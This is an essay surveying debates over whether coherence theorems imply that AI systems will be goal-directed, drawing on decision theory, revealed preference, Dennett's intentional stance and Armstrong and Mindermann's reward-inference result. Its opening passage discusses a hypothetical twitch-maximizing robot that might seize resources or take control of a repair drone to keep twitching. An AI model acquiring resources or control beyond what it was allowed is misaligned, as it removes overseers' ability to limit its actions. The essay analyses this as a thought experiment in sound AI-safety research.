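A commenter on Shah's 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that the constantly twitching robot could still be a threat if it were trying to maximize its chance of twitching in the future. A robot that breaks down can't twitch, so it might want to gain control of resources. The commenter asked whether the robot got one point for each moment it twitched, with the points added up.

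The ten-step example supports the reader's view of that kind of agent, which gives up a twitch now to protect later ones. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat. But he hadn't defined his robot by a utility function. He adopted another reader's suggestion of a random number generator connected to motor controls. Such a machine doesn't calculate utilities or try to bring anything about. It would put up a guard only if its random numbers happened to produce the right movements, and it would be as likely to do so in still air as in a gale.

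Shah added that if the random robot broke down, one could always say it had been maximizing a utility function that favoured breaking at that exact moment. Interfering with an agent can therefore only rule out particular act-based functions, because another will always fit. The table compares utility functions that we fixed before the wind blew, whereas Shah builds his afterwards, from a policy that already covers every disturbance. If a creature puts up the guard whenever the chance of a spoilt movement is above 10 percent, his construction gives it a point for doing so.

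Another commenter did propose a utility function for constant twitching, in which the first twitch counts for 1, the next for a third, the next for a ninth, and so on. All the later twitches together are worth only a half, so the agent never gives up a twitch now for any number of twitches later. In the ten-step example, its expected utility would be about 1.2 without the guard and 0.5 with it.

The first reader replied that this agent might become dangerous if something stopped it from twitching. With no present twitch to lose, it would do whatever let it start again soonest, perhaps even take control of a repair drone. The arithmetic also supports this. Suppose the creature's leg has jammed and one step of repairs would free it. Doing nothing is worth 0, while a repair followed by nine certain twitches is worth about 0.5.

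The commenter answered that in the standard formal models an agent can take any of its acts at every step, so nothing can stop it from twitching. The reader objected that in a real machine the connection between the controller and the motor can break.

They were using "twitch" for two different things. If twitching means sending a signal to the motor, the agent can still do it with a broken wire, and it keeps earning points even though the leg doesn't move. If twitching means moving the leg, the broken wire prevents everything the agent values, so the agent has a reason to mend it. The commenter pointed out that even if some acts could become unavailable, a utility function would still fit a robot that twitches when it can and otherwise takes the first available act in alphabetical order, so that it mends the wire only if mending is first on that list.

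## Can an agent that wants a whole history ever be shown to be inconsistent?

A robot that mends its broken wire only when "mend" comes first alphabetically among its options has strange but consistent preferences. To show that an agent is inconsistent, we would have to show that no single utility function fits its choices. The usual evidence is a circle of trades, as in a money pump. Such trades show inconsistency only if the agent ends up where it began, which depends on how much we include in an outcome.

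### Two definitions of coherent behaviour

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to an agent's preferences among mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment. Most of these preferences never show up in behaviour, because an agent that has received one outcome can't choose again among the others. Yudkowsky's argument that optimized agents will look coherent is about what an observer sees an agent do over time. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried two ways of extending the axioms to behaviour over time.

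One definition treats world-states as the outcomes, so every choice is between lotteries over the states that could follow. Behaviour is coherent on this definition if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always picks the act with the highest expected total value from then on. A state's total is its own value plus the expected total from the best course of action starting there. The past matters only as evidence about the present and future.

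Under the other definition, the outcomes are complete histories. Every choice is then between lotteries over histories, and the agent's next action can depend on the past in any way.

Ngo compares the definitions using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose a state records only which city she is in, she could have stayed in any of them for free, and she values money. She should have stayed in San Francisco if it is the best of the three, and she shouldn't have paid to come back if it isn't. No fixed values for the cities make the round trip her best choice, so the state definition counts her as incoherent.

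Under the history definition, the trip is not evidence that she is inconsistent, because she may rank histories in which she travels in a circle above the others open to her. As Shah had argued, some utility function over histories fits any series of choices, so this definition does not rule out any behavior.

Yudkowsky used almost the same trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky can't have been thinking of preferences over histories. But Shah had asked for a reason to expect AI systems to care about states instead of histories, and Ngo didn't know of a compelling one.

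### Songs and thousand-year books

Requiring wants to be about world-states would rule out some that nobody finds strange. Ngo imagines an author who hopes that someone will read her book every year for a thousand years. No single world-state shows whether she has succeeded, because by the final year all traces of the earlier readings may have vanished, or someone may have forged the records. Adding up the values of states, for example by giving a point for each year in which someone reads the book, doesn't capture her hope either. Missing one year would lower the total by only one point out of a thousand, even though by her standard she would have failed completely.

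Shah suggested another example to Ngo, a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish. She wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely remembering the rest, even though her state of mind might be the same as if she had played it all.

One could object that the air and the walls would still carry traces of what she had played. The laws of physics seem to be reversible, so the present state of the universe may in principle determine its whole past. Ngo set this objection aside because predictions about AI shouldn't depend on such fine detail. He added that if it works, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

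Wanting something that takes time is different from wanting one exact history. The musician can borrow a piano, replace a broken string or start again after a wrong note, because many histories contain a complete performance. She can choose her means as freely as the traveller who wants to be in Paris by Friday. Ruling out preferences over histories would exclude her along with the twitching creature, and would also exclude limits on how an AI system does its work. Ngo's example is Eric Drexler's proposal for AI built from services that each use a bounded amount of time and resources, a limit that can't be expressed in terms of a single world-state.

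### Sunburn and memories

Even under the state definition, the circular traveller counts as inconsistent only because we described her states so roughly. As Ngo points out, she never returns to exactly the same state. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, and the sun has moved. If she values being in San Francisco after seeing the other two cities more than being there before, every leg of the trip can be her best choice.

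We can't repair the definition by leaving memories out of states. An agent might go from a place it knows to be good to one it knows to be bad, learn something there and come back. If states didn't include memories, this trip would look like a pointless circle, even though a small amount of information can be very valuable.

No axiom forbids an agent to care enormously about details that people usually ignore, such as the exact pattern of static on a television screen. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we take her to be inconsistent. Strictly speaking, the second offer was of an ice cream together with a memory of having refused one, and she may care about that difference.

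Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky's claim has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, excluding those that extend over time. But then the standard arguments for coherence no longer apply, because they give no reason to sort outcomes that way. He preferred to rely on Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness rather than use formal coherence to predict behaviour. Ngo later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his overall argument.

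### The diner and the waiter

The traveller in Grace's example pays for a flight to Paris and another one home, and is satisfied because she wanted the days in between. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a diner who keeps paying a penny to swap one pizza for another until he is back to the one he started with. If he cares which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting money. But perhaps he doesn't care about pizza at all and is paying because he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

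Byrnes uses the diner to distinguish preferences about future states from all others. An agent with preferences about future states compares courses of action by the state of the world after they end, ideally long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way.

We could test whether the diner enjoys making the waiter run. If he does, he should be just as willing to pay the waiter to fetch a glass of water, and unwilling to pay for a swap with someone at the next table. If he fails both tests, we can reject that explanation. But he might enjoy making waiters run only when they are carrying pizza, or only on that particular evening. Some more detailed description of what he wants will fit the results, however many tests we devise.

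### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers had met this problem well before the dispute over AI. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome calls someone a Humean if they believe that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. An extreme Humean believes only this, while a moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theory seems to suit the moderate Humean well, because its axioms only restrict how preferences fit together.

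*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out in detail Broome's problem case, a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. Turning them down to visit Rome seems to him cultured rather than cowardly.

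His preferences form a circle, yet they make some sense. Broome's solution is fine individuation, which means counting two outcomes as different because of small details. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another. Maurice then has a consistent ranking:

1. staying at home without being a coward
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
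4. staying at home as a coward

Many ordinary preferences depend on the alternatives in this way. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recalls an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, she reasonably takes the small one to be polite.

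But the same treatment works for anyone. Filipović describes an investor called Herb who cares only about his returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of certain shares when he sees them next to certain others. We can split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which he ranks highest, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which he ranks lowest. His preferences are now as consistent as Maurice's. Splitting one option in this way removes any cycle of preferences, so transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

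### Preferences that nobody can act on

The philosopher James Dreier examined the same problem in "Rational Preference" (1996), 22 years before Shah's essay. He distinguished practical preferences, which are between options an agent could face in a single choice, from impractical ones. Maurice's preference for Rome over mountaineering is practical. A preference between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome is impractical, because he can never face that choice. If mountaineering is his alternative to staying at home, he isn't turning down Rome by staying.

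Transitivity still applies to this impractical preference. Maurice ranks staying at home after turning down Rome above going to Rome, and going to Rome above mountaineering, so his preferences are inconsistent unless he also ranks staying at home after turning down Rome above mountaineering. But no behaviour could reveal this inconsistency, because he can never choose between those last two options.

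Dreier also saw that choices made at different times can't show that someone's preferences are circular. If she picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, she can say that Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y were different options. This is Ngo's point about sunburn, applied to any series of choices.

Fine descriptions also create a problem for the theorems. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities. In his theory, an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every circumstance the agent might be in. The theorem requires the agent to have preferences about all such rules, including constant acts, which give the same outcome in every circumstance.

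A constant act, which has the same outcome in every state of the world, is easy to imagine if the outcome is $100. It is impossible if the outcome is walking home dry through the rain, because in some states it doesn't rain. If outcomes are complete histories, they all have this problem. A history in which it rains, for example, can't come about in a state where it doesn't, so no act leads to that history in every state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have a similar problem, since a history in which nobody ever tosses a coin can't be the prize in a coin toss.

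Yet Savage also required descriptions to include everything relevant to the agent, as Mamou notes. The two requirements conflict for an agent that cares about whole histories. We can ask the agent which of the impossible acts it would prefer if it imagined them, but then the theorem depends on preferences the agent can never act on. Filipović takes constant acts as a precedent for Dreier's impractical preferences, because people can seldom choose constant acts either.

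The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't need such acts. It assigns a desirability to a proposition, such as "Maurice stays at home", by averaging the values of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice values staying at home without being a coward at 3, going to Rome at 2, mountaineering at 1 and staying at home as a coward at 0. If he thinks there is an even chance that staying at home would be cowardly, then staying at home has a desirability of 1.5, between Rome and mountaineering.

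But Maurice usually knows what the alternative to staying at home is. Staying is worth 3 when the alternative is Rome, so he stays, and 0 when it is mountaineering, so he goes. His circle of choices fits Jeffrey's theory as well as it fits Savage's. Mamou likewise concludes that changing the theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational, because he can still say that "staying at home" didn't fully describe what he was choosing.

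### Broome's rule: count only differences that could matter

Broome proposed that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, so that transitivity can again rule out some preferences. Filipović explains that this depends on whether the difference changes how good the outcome is. If it is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, Maurice may count the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes. Herb's odd dislikes presumably don't make Fiat a worse investment, so he has to count Fiat as one outcome, and his preferences are then circular.

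Broome also gave a version that lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the outcomes differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Humeans can't accept either version, since both imply that certain preferences are irrational on their own. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

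Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory assumes a description already includes everything relevant to the agent, and tests preferences only under that description. Maurice may list three outcomes or four, but he can't claim that both lists are complete. Choosing the list requires a separate theory. Filipović replies that this doesn't exclude Herb, who cares very much which shares appear together and would include that in any complete description.

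Broome's own rule has trouble with cases only slightly different from Maurice's. In one of Filipović's variations, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see some. The rule was supposed to determine whether he may reasonably count this feeling, but we need to know that already to tell whether the feeling makes staying at home worse in the sense Broome needs. If silliness counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred doesn't, and if it doesn't count, Maurice has little reason to follow a rule that makes him ignore something he cares about.

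The creature that wants one exact history presumably breaks the rule. If nothing makes it rational to care so much about a single twitch, the rule requires the creature to be indifferent between histories that differ only in that twitch, and it isn't. This shows that the creature wants something senseless, which we could have said without any theorem, but not that its preferences conflict with one another.

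### Dreier's test: ask the agent

Dreier wanted to let Maurice keep his preferences without telling him what he may care about. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares how mountaineering relates to the particular alternative of staying at home. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational. If he does care, he should be able to imagine staying at home without the cowardice, and should prefer that to mountaineering.

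Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses staying at home over Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Yet nothing suggests that she would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes.

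Dreier's test can survive this if we apply it to Rome, the outcome that Mauricette herself divides in two. She ranks visiting Rome after turning down the mountains first, then mountaineering, then staying at home, and finally visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home. We can now ask whether she prefers the first of these to staying at home, and she presumably does. Mamou considers a broader amendment that would check every preference of this kind, but objects that people would have to make a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

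Herb is a harder case for Dreier. Filipović points out that Herb can sincerely say he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and to "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". He therefore passes Dreier's test, although his choices still form the same cycle. People can fail the test if they haven't thought about their preferences or don't care about the differences they would need to cite, but someone who cares about all of those differences can't fail it. Neither can the agent that wants an exact history, since by definition it cares about every detail.

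### Wentworth's measuring stick

Wentworth proposes measuring an agent's preferences by how much of a resource it is willing to spend. More of the resource must be better, other things being equal, and amounts of it must add up. Money usually meets both conditions. If someone pays a dollar to change an anchovy pizza for pepperoni, another to change that for mushroom and a third to get anchovy back, then either she has no utility function over toppings, or more money isn't better for her when the topping is the same.

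She might still be maximizing utility over something else, such as her history of changing toppings. Wentworth allows this but finds it no more interesting than saying that a rock excels at sitting still. He thinks the systems worth worrying about are those that steer part of the world into a small range of states. Such systems generally need resources like money and energy, so they tend not to throw them away.

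This test then works only if we know that the agent wants the resource. Byrnes's diner values money, but he also values what he gets for it, which isn't a topping. The creature with one favourite history values money only where that history contains some. If the history includes giving away three dollars, the creature will give them away. Measuring their choices in money shows that neither is maximizing a utility function over toppings that money can measure, but it doesn't show that either has inconsistent preferences.

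Wentworth left open the related problem of how to work out which things are resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. Information makes this harder even in our own world, because an agent that spends money to learn something may look wasteful to anyone who counts only the money.

Losing money doesn't always reveal circular preferences either. Suppose Maurice, with his consistent ranking of four outcomes, is due to go mountaineering. He pays a little to go to Rome instead, and then a little more to stay at home. The trader now offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up where he started, with less money. If he had foreseen the last offer, he would have stopped at Rome.

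Broome thought this trader was cheating. By offering the mountains again, the trader makes staying at home worse, which Broome compared to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović disagrees, because the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't and takes nothing by force. If money pumps are meant to show the benefit of consistency, consistent people should be safe from trades like these. He concludes that the argument works only for things people can exchange regardless of the alternatives, such as a trip to Rome. Maurice's preferences are circular again when they are described as preferences between such things.

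Filipović would accept this result and give up the idea that everyone's preferences must be transitive in every situation. Maurice could take the first option he finds acceptable, which would keep him out of the trader's cycle of trades. Filipović cites a 2016 paper in which Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked at over 100 studies of people violating the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had turned those people into money pumps. On this view, we can show that Maurice's preferences are intransitive, but that isn't enough to show that anything is wrong with them.

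Filipović's way of describing outcomes allows them to include some facts about the past. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different outcomes, because a person can end up with either, whatever else was on offer. The same seems true of playing a song right through. It isn't true of "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen", or of any complete history that records which offers the agent received. Sorting outcomes this way would therefore allow the musician's want and exclude Herb's excuse, while neither of Ngo's definitions does both.

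### Moral rules as rankings of histories

Moral philosophers redescribe theories in a similar way, which they call consequentializing. A consequentialist theory tells people to bring about the best outcome. A rule against lying can be put in this form, even though it can forbid a lie that would have good results. If we rank every history in which a person lies below every history in which she doesn't, she obeys the rule by bringing about the best history she can. Ngo similarly remarks that people who judge acts by duties or virtues care about histories more than states, and that almost everyone judges this way to some extent.

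A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued that caring about histories is the purest form of consequentialism, because what happens along the way is a consequence too, but suspected that a value such as liberty might not fit. Whether a person is free to leave depends partly on what would happen if she tried, and a history in which she never tries may not show that.

Consequentializing becomes harder if everyone has to share one ranking. Suppose Ann mustn't lie even to prevent a lie by Bob, and Bob mustn't lie even to prevent a lie by Ann. If we describe histories only by who lies, a ranking that fits Ann's rule puts the history in which she lies below the one in which Bob lies, and a ranking that fits Bob's rule does the reverse. We could give Ann and Bob separate rankings, or we could describe the histories in more detail and rank lies told to prevent another person's lie below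 all other lies. The second option gives a single ranking that fits both rules, though hardly anyone would give that ranking as their reason for not lying.

Finer descriptions can't make a moral theory consequentialist if it implies that a person sometimes does wrong whatever she does, for instance because she has made two promises and can keep only one. Any ranking of a finite number of options puts at least one of them at the top, and a consequentialist theory permits that one. Shah's construction avoids this problem because an agent always does something, even if it only stands still, and the construction puts whatever it does at the top.

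## Is utility a summary of behaviour or a fact about the mind?

Whether an agent wants what Shah's construction ranks highest depends on what we mean by attributing a utility function to the agent. On the behaviourist reading, a utility function only summarizes what an agent does or would choose, while on the mentalist reading it describes internal states that cause those choices. Economists and philosophers argued about these readings long before the dispute about AI, which repeats much of their argument.

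### Revealed preference

The behaviourist reading in economics comes mainly from a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists had explained purchases by the utility buyers got from goods, but nobody could observe that utility. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, Samuelson wanted a scientific theory of demand that would not be open to the complaint that utility is purely subjective. He started from what people buy. His main assumption was that if someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she could afford the first.

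Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper spends $10 on six apples and two loaves. She could have had two apples and three loaves for $8. A month later loaves cost $5, and she spends $17 on two apples and three loaves, although her earlier basket would have cost only $16. We can tell from her receipts that her purchases violate Samuelson's assumption, without knowing anything about her feelings.

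The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially strict version in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). Moscati (2021) reports in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that they held that a person prefers x to y if and only if she would choose x over y given the opportunity, and that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms. If they are right, Shah's result is no surprise, because saying that a creature maximizes utility by twitching just means that it twitches.

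Amartya Sen objected in 1993 that choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other on their own. We can call two choices inconsistent only if we know what the person was trying to do. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives another version of Sen's polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, she takes the medium one, but when only the medium and the small are left, she takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, since she takes the medium apple over the small one in the first and the small one over the medium in the second.

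She has made a mistake if she wants the biggest apple she can get, but not if she wants the biggest one she can take without seeming greedy. Her choices are the same in both cases, so whether she has made a mistake must depend on her aims. This is awkward for a behaviourist, because the axioms were supposed to determine which choices are consistent without reference to aims.

### Preferences as causes of choice

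Mentalists also object that choices depend on beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, two men eat at the same pizzeria. One likes it best, while the other prefers the pizzeria down the road but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. We could work out each man's preferences if we knew his beliefs, but *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) points out that we can't infer a person's beliefs from behaviour without already knowing something about what the person values.

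Even a complete record of someone's preferences may not be enough to determine what they believe. In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the same preferences can fit two sets of beliefs that differ on which of two events is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored his theory.

People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter's preference about who wins an election helps explain her vote, but she doesn't choose the winner. In game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others do, each player must likewise rank outcomes that only another player can bring about.

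The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. It ranks alternatives by everything the person considers relevant, and it leads to a choice only together with her beliefs.

Dietrich and List reach a similar view from the philosophy of science. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, although nobody sees an electron directly. The best theories of economic choice require things that play the roles of preferences and beliefs, so if economics is a normal science, we should provisionally accept that these are real too. They add that something is a preference at least partly because of the role it plays in motivating action, and that it need not correspond to any particular piece of brain tissue.

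Moscati doubts that economics has a single best theory. Some respectable theories explain decisions by rules of thumb and contain no preferences, so the argument would make preferences real according to one theory and rules of thumb real according to another. Christopher Clarke objects in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) that if preferences are whatever plays a certain role, claims about them reduce to claims about which inputs produce which outputs, and a behaviourist could accept those.

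Dietrich and List's best reply is probably the example of a dinner guest choosing an apple. She might have an elaborate ranking in which each apple's place depends on which others are on offer, or she might like large apples and follow a rule of politeness. Both explanations can fit all her choices of apple, but they describe different mental processes. We could ask her which is right, or see how she chooses among things other than apples.

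### Thoma's defence of the behavioural reading

The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that we have to describe a person's options as she sees them. The man who thinks the other pizzeria is closed isn't choosing between two pizzerias, so his choice reveals no preference for the one he is in. This brings in beliefs and so gives up part of the behaviourist programme, but Thoma still takes a preference to be nothing more than what someone does or would choose from the options described that way.

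She ignores the mental causes of choice mainly because there are so many kinds. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long calculation, and economists have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory that leaves out the causes can cover all of these.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds that mentalists attribute attitudes that hardly anyone has. We usually explain why someone drank from a mug by saying she wanted coffee. But she doesn't want coffee in all circumstances, so decision theory needs a preference for something like drinking coffee in the morning, when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. It is implausible that a mental state this detailed caused her to pick up the mug. Thoma thinks we should treat the detailed preferences as a record of choices and use them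 to infer simpler desires, such as the desire for coffee.

Hausman answers that nobody's choices are that detailed either. A person drinks coffee one day and tea another, and in both theories it is an idealization to say that she ranks complete circumstances. He also doubts that we can avoid talking about the mind by appealing to hypothetical choices. Saying that someone would choose toast over bran flakes means that she would choose toast if she believed she could have either, and Hausman counts a disposition that depends on a belief as a mental state.

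Thoma's complaint about detail applies most strongly to the creature that wants one exact history. A behaviourist can write down the formula for its utility without claiming anything about its mind, but a mentalist who takes the formula literally has to find something inside the creature that represents an entire course of events.

### What the theory can advise

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behaviourist one to say how they should choose.

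The traveller choosing among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam shows why the interpretation of utility matters for advice. On the behaviourist reading, saying that Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 for her just means that she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and she already maximizes expected utility.

Suppose instead that utility measures how strongly she desires each city, and that her desire for Bangkok is halfway between her desires for the other two, at 0.5. The lottery's expected utility is still 0.75, so to maximize expected utility she must now prefer the lottery. But her preferences already satisfy all four axioms, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives her no reason to change them. Perhaps she dislikes risk. A mentalist who thinks she should take the lottery needs a further argument that she should multiply her desire for each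 city by its probability and add up the results.

The behaviourist's advice, to keep one's preferences consistent with one another, has firmer support but gives less guidance. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, describes the objection that such advice can't restrict what anyone does in a new situation. An agent that ranks complete histories is always in a new situation, so consistency with its past choices rules out nothing it might do next.

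### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, held a view that fits neither reading. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, assume that it will function as its designer intended, or take the intentional stance. When we take the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its position, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when she assumes that it wants to win and has noticed her threat to its queen. Predicting its moves by tracing the current through its circuits would be much harder.

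For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. He considered the objection that even a lectern would then have them. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. Dennett concluded that the lectern has no beliefs or desires, because we gain no predictive power by attributing them to it.

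A strict behaviourist defines each preference by a choice between two options. Dennett instead attributed beliefs and desires together, to make sense of a whole pattern of behaviour, and he thought such an attribution could be wrong even if it fitted everything the agent had done. Unlike the mentalists, he denied that each desire must match a separate state inside the agent. If two sets of beliefs and desires predicted someone's behaviour equally well, he thought there might be no further fact about which set was really hers. Dietrich and List think there can be such a fact, and that her own reports or evidence about how her mind works could help to find it.

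### Health points

In the dispute about AI, Grace defended mentalism against Shah. In her view, the twitching creature is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, even though an observer can describe it as coherent.

Ngo replied that nobody had yet explained what those are. He called the kind of utility maximization that Shah attacked "behavioural", because it defines the utility function by what the agent does. He agreed with Shah that it fits every agent. Grace wanted an internal kind instead, but she suggested that whether something inside an agent is a preference depends on something like whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo considered this another behavioural definition, open to the same objection.

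Her suggestion excludes more than Shah's construction does, provided that "outcomes" don't include the agent's own movements. A creature whose twitches don't favour any particular outcome would then have no preferences. But this result comes from her definition of a preference, not from the theorems about expected utility.

Ngo compared utility to health points in computer games. A character loses some with each injury and dies when none are left. One could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, for instance that it is always good to have more. Health points are related to real health, since real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but that doesn't mean that a person has a number of health points or that a doctor should try to increase it. Ngo thought that utility was related to real goals in a similar way, and that the mathematics made arguments about AI look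 stronger than they were.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo took up the comparison to defend coherence arguments. He imagined a proof that doctors who must decide which patients to treat first do best if they give each patient a number of health points. A patient who reaches zero very probably dies, and a bullet in the thigh takes about five points from anyone. Kokotajlo thought such a proof would greatly advance the understanding of health and risk, even though it relied on an ordinary, undefined notion of damage. He thought coherence arguments could be just as valuable before anyone had defined a preference precisely.

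Ngo granted that such a system would be useful for deciding whom to treat first, and compared this to the use of utilities in economics. But he expected it to do harm if someone used it to design an artificial liver. A liver consists of cells, tissues and chemical pathways, and a designer told to maximise its health points would learn nothing about any of them. He thought people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make a similar mistake, because understanding goals requires an account of concepts, instincts and desires and how they work together.

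Another commenter hoped to rescue utility functions by allowing only those that make sense as descriptions of a thinking agent, which would exclude a function that encodes a single history. Ngo doubted this would work, because early AI researchers had tried for decades to translate the concepts in people's minds into formal symbols and had failed badly, though he admitted the parallel was loose.

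### Two parked cars

Grace uses an example to show that inner preferences can differ while behaviour stays the same. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying sitting there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each refuses to go where the other wants. Neither car moves. Grace expects the first car to stay and the second to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement, which is part of her case that inner conflict creates pressure to change.

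A behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can also tell these cars apart. If the road to the sea were closed, the second couple might set off for the mountains, while the first would stay put. Knowing about the quarrel lets us predict this.

The example works because the parts of each car are people, and we know how to find out what people want. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, may contain nothing that corresponds to a partner with a favourite outing. The cars therefore show that present behaviour can hide inner differences, but they don't show what would count as a preference inside a machine, which was Ngo's question.

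### One policy, three rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer what an agent wants from its behaviour unless we assume something about how it chooses. They were concerned with machines that watch people, infer what they want and then help them get it. People often fail to serve their own aims, so the machine has to infer a person's reward function and her planner together. The reward function scores each act in each situation. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her biases and mistakes.

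Take a creature that twitches left when it is light and right when it is dark. The table gives three reward functions for it.

| Situation and act | First reward | Opposite reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, twitch left (what it does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Light, twitch right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark, twitch left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark, twitch right (what it does) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Three different rewards can each fit a creature that twitches left in the light and right in the dark. The first is Shah's act-based function, which fits if the creature always picks the act with the highest score. The second is the opposite reward, which fits if the creature always picks the act with the lowest score, and so does as badly as possible by its own standards. The third is a constant reward, which fits if the creature's planner produces these twitches whatever the rewards are.

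Any other reward function would fit the creature's behaviour just as well, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the creature would do in situations that never arise. Wentworth had pointed out that such knowledge can rule out utility functions, but this works only if we assume the agent is maximizing one.

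The same problem arises with people. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. A machine that tries to help without being able to tell which is true may do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function for which the gap between its result and the best possible one is at least half the largest possible gap.

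Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each of the three pairs in the table takes only a few more instructions than the policy, so all three are among the simplest explanations. Simplicity also can't separate a plausible account of a person from one in which every reward has the opposite sign and she pursues the lowest score, because reversing the signs adds almost nothing to the program.

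These results assume a reasonable programming language. In a language invented for the purpose, the correct account of a person could be a single character long, and simplicity would then favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proving it, that the accounts people would accept are more complex than the ones in the table, because they have to specify exactly how biased a person is. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include details like this.

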